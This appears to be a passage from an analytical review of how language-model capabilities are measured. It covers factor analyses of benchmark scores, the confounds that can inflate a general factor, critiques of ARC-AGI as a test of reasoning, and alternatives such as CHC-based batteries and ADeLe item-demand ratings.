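Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one strong general factor and a weaker one for reading and specialist knowledge. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive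 Abilities*, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, each found a single dominant dimension. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found a single dominant dimension in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17%, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
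| Epoch AI | not stated | up to 39 | about half |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies used different methods and tests, so their percentages are only roughly comparable, but most are higher than the 40 to 50 percent typical in people. Ilić and Gignac's tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests.

The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement over the number of factors mainly to changes in the available models and to overly narrow sets of benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues' result is also the least secure, because their statistical model fit the data poorly and 21 of the 29 AI models they studied came from three companies. Their three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them.

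A factor's name also may not fully describe what it measures. Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor had its highest loadings on two tests designed to detect biased answers. It also had high loadings on school math problems (0.96) and a test of patterns in abstract symbols (0.74), as its name suggests, but its loading on a law-school reasoning test was only 0.46. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on this factor, so it may partly reflect how well a model does what a question asks.

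### Other sources of a common factor

Test scores can share a common factor without reflecting a common ability. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so release date alone will make scores correlate. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line trend over time accounts for 47 percent of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. If the two tests had nothing else in common, their correlation would still be √0.47 × √0.72, or about 0.58. Spearman applied the same rule to school marks, with ability in place of release date.

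After Krakauer removed the release-date trend from all five tests, the first dimension still explained 77 percent of the variation, down from 90, so release date is only part of the explanation. Models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general factor score. Models also learn from overlapping internet text, and their developers work to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

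Near-duplicate models can also inflate the correlation between tests. Suppose a sample contains ten slight variants of a strong model, which score about 80 on each of two tests, and ten variants of a weak one, which score about 40 on each. The correlation across the 20 models will be close to 1, but the sample contains only two independent cases, and with two cases the correlation is always this high if one model beats the other on both tests.

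Ilić and Gignac tried to avoid counting variants of the same model separately. They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed those with nearly identical scores, and then removed those with similar names and the same number of parameters. They got much the same results with looser filters that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models. However, you can't always tell from a model's name which original it comes from. The models' scores on a US history test also suggest two clusters, because the median was 79, the mean was 65, and the distribution was flatter than a uniform one. One cluster may have consisted of models that could hardly do better than guess on multiple-choice questions. Any tests that separate such models from the rest will correlate strongly with each other.

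Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they improve them all at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

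A second, weaker dimension in Epoch AI's data slightly favors the contingent explanation. Models at one end were good at operating software but relatively bad at vision and advanced math, and the top five were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits apparently did not spread to everything else. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because the second dimension was only borderline significant.

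Krakauer goes further and argues that models are becoming more specialized. On four tests, the first dimension explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a change. Krakauer also takes the mostly negative correlations that remain after subtracting the general factor, which average −0.24, as a sign of specialization. But some of this pattern follows from the subtraction itself. Because the five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, the remainders of each model's scores must add up to about zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

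AI models have a general factor in the statistical sense, so a model with high scores on several benchmarks can be expected to do well on another of the same kind. This doesn't show that the models share one reasoning ability.

### How puzzle scores relate to other scores

The general factor provides little evidence about abstraction puzzles unless the tests used to derive it include some. Ilić and Gignac did not include a matrix test. To represent fluid reasoning, they used two sets of math problems and a test of choosing the most plausible next event, for example after a woman tries to wash a dog that is running away.

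Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on matrices, spatial memory and adapting to a changed rule. Scores on picture matrices correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2 but at only 0.09 with the average of 11 general benchmarks. At face value, picture matrices and ARC-AGI-2 measure much the same thing, and it is almost unrelated to what the general benchmarks measure.

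These correlations are very uncertain. Only six models had ARC-AGI-2 scores, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.20 to 0.99. Even with all ten models, the interval for the second would run from −0.57 to 0.68. Some models may also have scored well on the matrices without working out the rules, because the matrices came from RAVEN, whose answer choices can reveal the right answer.

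By contrast, *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025), a small study of humor, reports a rank correlation of 0.65 between ARC-AGI scores and scores on HumorBench, a test of understanding jokes. The correlation rose to 0.94 without OpenAI's o-series models, whose ARC scores came from versions trained on ARC puzzles. Judging by the reported significance levels, the two figures appear to be based on nine and six models. If the pattern is real, training for a puzzle raises a model's score more than it improves the model's other abilities, so the score becomes a worse measure of those abilities.

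Correlations in larger collections of scores can be inflated by including models released years apart, which rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as math and coding, but some of these benchmarks cover models released years apart. Epoch AI also combines 59 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, into an overall index of capability, so a correlation between either test and the index would be partly built in.

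Abstraction tests don't always agree with one another either, as Inkling 2 Small's very different scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 show.

The most useful evidence would be about predictive validity, or how well scores predict performance at something else that matters. Psychologists can defend short IQ tests partly because IQs correlate with job performance. No published study appears to compare models' ARC scores with the quality of their work in real jobs. Such a study would need to compare models released at about the same time, because otherwise it might show only that newer models do better at both.

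### The narrowness objection

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue that ARC covers too little of human reasoning to measure general intelligence. The paper introduces their own test, ProofGrid, in which models write, check and repair proofs in symbolic logic.

Nobody has shown that ARC scores correlate with fluid intelligence or with g, and ARC's resemblance to Raven's matrices is not enough to establish that they do. Test takers choose an answer in Raven's, but in ARC they have to construct one, search through more possible rules, and get used to unfamiliar grids of colored cells. Any of these differences could change what the scores depend on.

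Even a test that matched Raven's perfectly would leave out much of fluid reasoning. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory divides fluid reasoning into three parts: deduction, which psychologists test mostly with words; reasoning about quantities; and induction, which they often test with figures. Arkoudas and Batzoglou place both Raven's and ARC only under induction. They add that serious induction, as in science, almost always involves stating hypotheses and evidence in language. They see language as central to human thought, not as school knowledge that a fair test should remove.

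Arkoudas and Batzoglou also distinguish two kinds of abstraction. Perceptual abstraction lets someone see that two different shapes are both triangles. Conceptual abstraction groups things by what they do or how they relate, even when they look nothing alike. For example, a thermometer, a clock and a yardstick are all measuring instruments, and concepts such as justice and entropy have no appearance. Arkoudas and Batzoglou place visual puzzles between the two kinds but much closer to perceptual abstraction, whereas science and mathematics depend on conceptual abstraction.

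Finally, Arkoudas and Batzoglou apply the usual fairness argument to visual tests. They argue that a visual test is unfair to a test taker with poor vision, just as a written test was unfair to army recruits who couldn't read English. People group colored cells into objects effortlessly because of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which language models lack. They cite *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025), which split ARC-type puzzles into two stages. One model described the images in words, and a model then reasoned from the description. Better descriptions improved the results considerably even when the reasoning model stayed the same, and a manual check traced about 80 percent of failures to perceptual errors.

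The complaint about fairness is weaker when models receive the grids as numbers, as they have in many ARC tests. The models then don't have to read a picture, though they still have to find the objects in rows of digits. This complaint also matters less now that the strongest models solve most of these puzzles. The complaint about narrowness matters more, because people may see a high score and assume the model has abilities that the puzzles never required.

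The line between perceptual and conceptual abstraction is less clear than Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest. Fox and Mitchum argued that the hardest matrices require relations that aren't visible in the figures. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, players recognize a switch by what it does, which is also how people recognize a measuring instrument. These concepts are still very simple, and none of the puzzles requires a concept like entropy. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which compares human and AI reasoning on more natural problems, raises the same doubt about how far ARC results generalize.

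ProofGrid is also narrow. It corrects the bias toward induction by testing deduction, and its symbols have no everyday meaning. By Arkoudas and Batzoglou's own argument, a good test of reasoning would include both induction and deduction, and would use words, numbers and figures.

### Finding a missing ability

Defenders of ARC can reply that it was never meant to cover everything. Its early results were notable because ordinary people could solve puzzles that the best models could not. A driver's eye test is similarly narrow. It can't show that someone is able to drive, but it can detect poor eyesight, which the written exam doesn't measure.

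Arkoudas and Batzoglou anticipate this reply and answer that ARC is named and publicized as a test of abstraction, reasoning and progress toward general intelligence, and that a failure may show only poor vision. A more modest description of the test would deal with the first objection. The second is more serious, because a failure shows that an ability is missing only if a test taker who had the ability could have shown it in the format provided.

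The spatial memory test in Haznitrama and colleagues' study illustrates both the reply and its limit. The test taker searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and loses points for reopening boxes that can't contain one. People averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves. Several models did very badly on the hard version with pictures, even though they always had the full record. Their general benchmark scores alone would not have revealed this weakness.

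GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added text to the pictures, though the text contained no new information about the boxes. GPT-5 could evidently use the information once it was in words, so its main difficulty was probably reading the pictures. The researchers instead conclude that models struggle to use information, while people struggle to remember it. The test found a real weakness, but identifying it required the version with text.

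A puzzle should correlate highly with a longer set of tests if it is meant to replace them. But a puzzle used to find gaps is most useful when it reveals something the other tests miss, so a low correlation with them can be a good sign, as long as the puzzle's scores are reliable.

### Batteries based on human abilities

One alternative is to test many abilities separately. *M3GIA* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,800 multiple-choice questions built around five broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Two-thirds of the questions include an image. The questions come in six languages, and the researchers took culturally specific material from native sources instead of translating it from English. They left out memory and processing speed because these depend heavily on technology outside the model, and they left out hearing because few models could process sound.

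They tested 24 models and 480 people. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a very uneven profile:

| Percent correct | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning: induction | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| Fluid reasoning: deduction | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| Fluid reasoning: quantities | 71.2 | 33.9 |
| General knowledge | 79.1 | 72.3 |
| Mathematical knowledge | 65.4 | 42.8 |
| Reading and writing | 78.1 | 79.6 |
| Visual processing | 81.1 | 46.3 |

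GPT-4o nearly matched people at deduction but trailed them by 29 percentage points at induction. Someone who tested only induction would have underestimated its deduction, which supports Arkoudas and Batzoglou's case for sampling several kinds of reasoning.

Song and colleagues also calculated an overall score for each AI model, using a factor model they had fitted to the human results. This score assumes that abilities combine in machines as they do in people, which may not be true, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo pointed out. The separate scores don't depend on that assumption.

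*A Definition of AGI* uses the same theory to set a standard rather than to look for a factor. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) summarizes its standard for general intelligence in an AI system as matching the versatility of a well-educated adult. Models from 2025 did well where knowledge helped but had severe weaknesses elsewhere, particularly in storing long-term memories. A matrix test would not have revealed the memory weakness, because all the information a test taker needs is on the page.

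The definition also differs from Chollet's. Aguilera Briones points out that it measures a profile of abilities, while Chollet's measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so the same system could do well by one and badly by the other. Even if the two measures were correlated, they would still measure different things.

### Rating what each item demands

Another alternative is ADeLe, a method Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, which uses a set of scales to rate how much of each ability, including knowledge, an item demands. Like the C-test, it derives difficulty from the item itself, but it gives each item a profile of ratings instead of a single level. Comparing an item's profile with a model's shows where the model is likely to fail.

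A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a prediction works. A model has a level of 4 in abstraction and 2 in knowledge of chemistry. Its chance of meeting any one demand is

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (ability − demand)))

When a model's ability equals the demand, its chance of success is 50 percent. If the model has to meet two demands, and success at one is independent of success at the other, its chance of meeting both is the product of the two chances.

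| Item | Abstraction demanded | Chance | Chemistry demanded | Chance | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A matrix of shapes | 3 | 88% | 0 | 98% | 86% |
| Finding the rule behind a set of reactions | 3 | 88% | 3 | 12% | 10% |

Both items demand the same amount of abstraction, so a tester who knew only how well the model handles abstraction would predict 88 percent for each. That prediction is about right for the matrix but badly wrong for the reactions.

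Such a method is best tested on new tasks that were not used to estimate the model's abilities. If the predictions are accurate, the model should solve about 86 of every 100 new items given an 86 percent chance of success, and about 10 of every 100 given a 10 percent chance. The method should also predict better than simpler ones, such as using the model's average success rate for every item. That average would be about 48 percent across these two groups, which could match the overall result but would miss each group's rate by about 38 percentage points.

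### Controlling for knowledge, measuring it or ignoring it

Raven and Chollet tried to hold knowledge constant by choosing tasks that need very little of it. Their puzzles therefore can't show whether a test taker can reason with knowledge, which most skilled work requires. The puzzles also don't fully control for knowledge in machines, because what a model learns from synthetic practice grids is knowledge too, though nonverbal.

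Measuring knowledge avoids this gap in coverage, but it takes many more items, and someone has to judge what each one demands. That judgment can be wrong for a particular model. A question that requires reasoning from most people may require only recall from a model whose training data included it. Ratings based on what people find demanding can also underestimate difficulty, and would have missed how much harder the shuffled alphabets made the puzzles for GPT-4.

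Overall averages, such as Epoch AI's index, don't separate knowledge from reasoning. They are easy to compute, and they may predict a model's score on a new test well if that test resembles the old ones. But they can't show why a model succeeded, so they give little warning of where it will fail. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5 percent on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, yet it consistently ranked in the bottom half of the 24 models that Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested on ProofGrid. On one proof-writing task it scored 6 percent, while o3 scored 22 percent. Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute the contrast between o4-mini's AIME and ProofGrid results to the mathematical knowledge that helps with competition problems but not with proofs about meaningless symbols.
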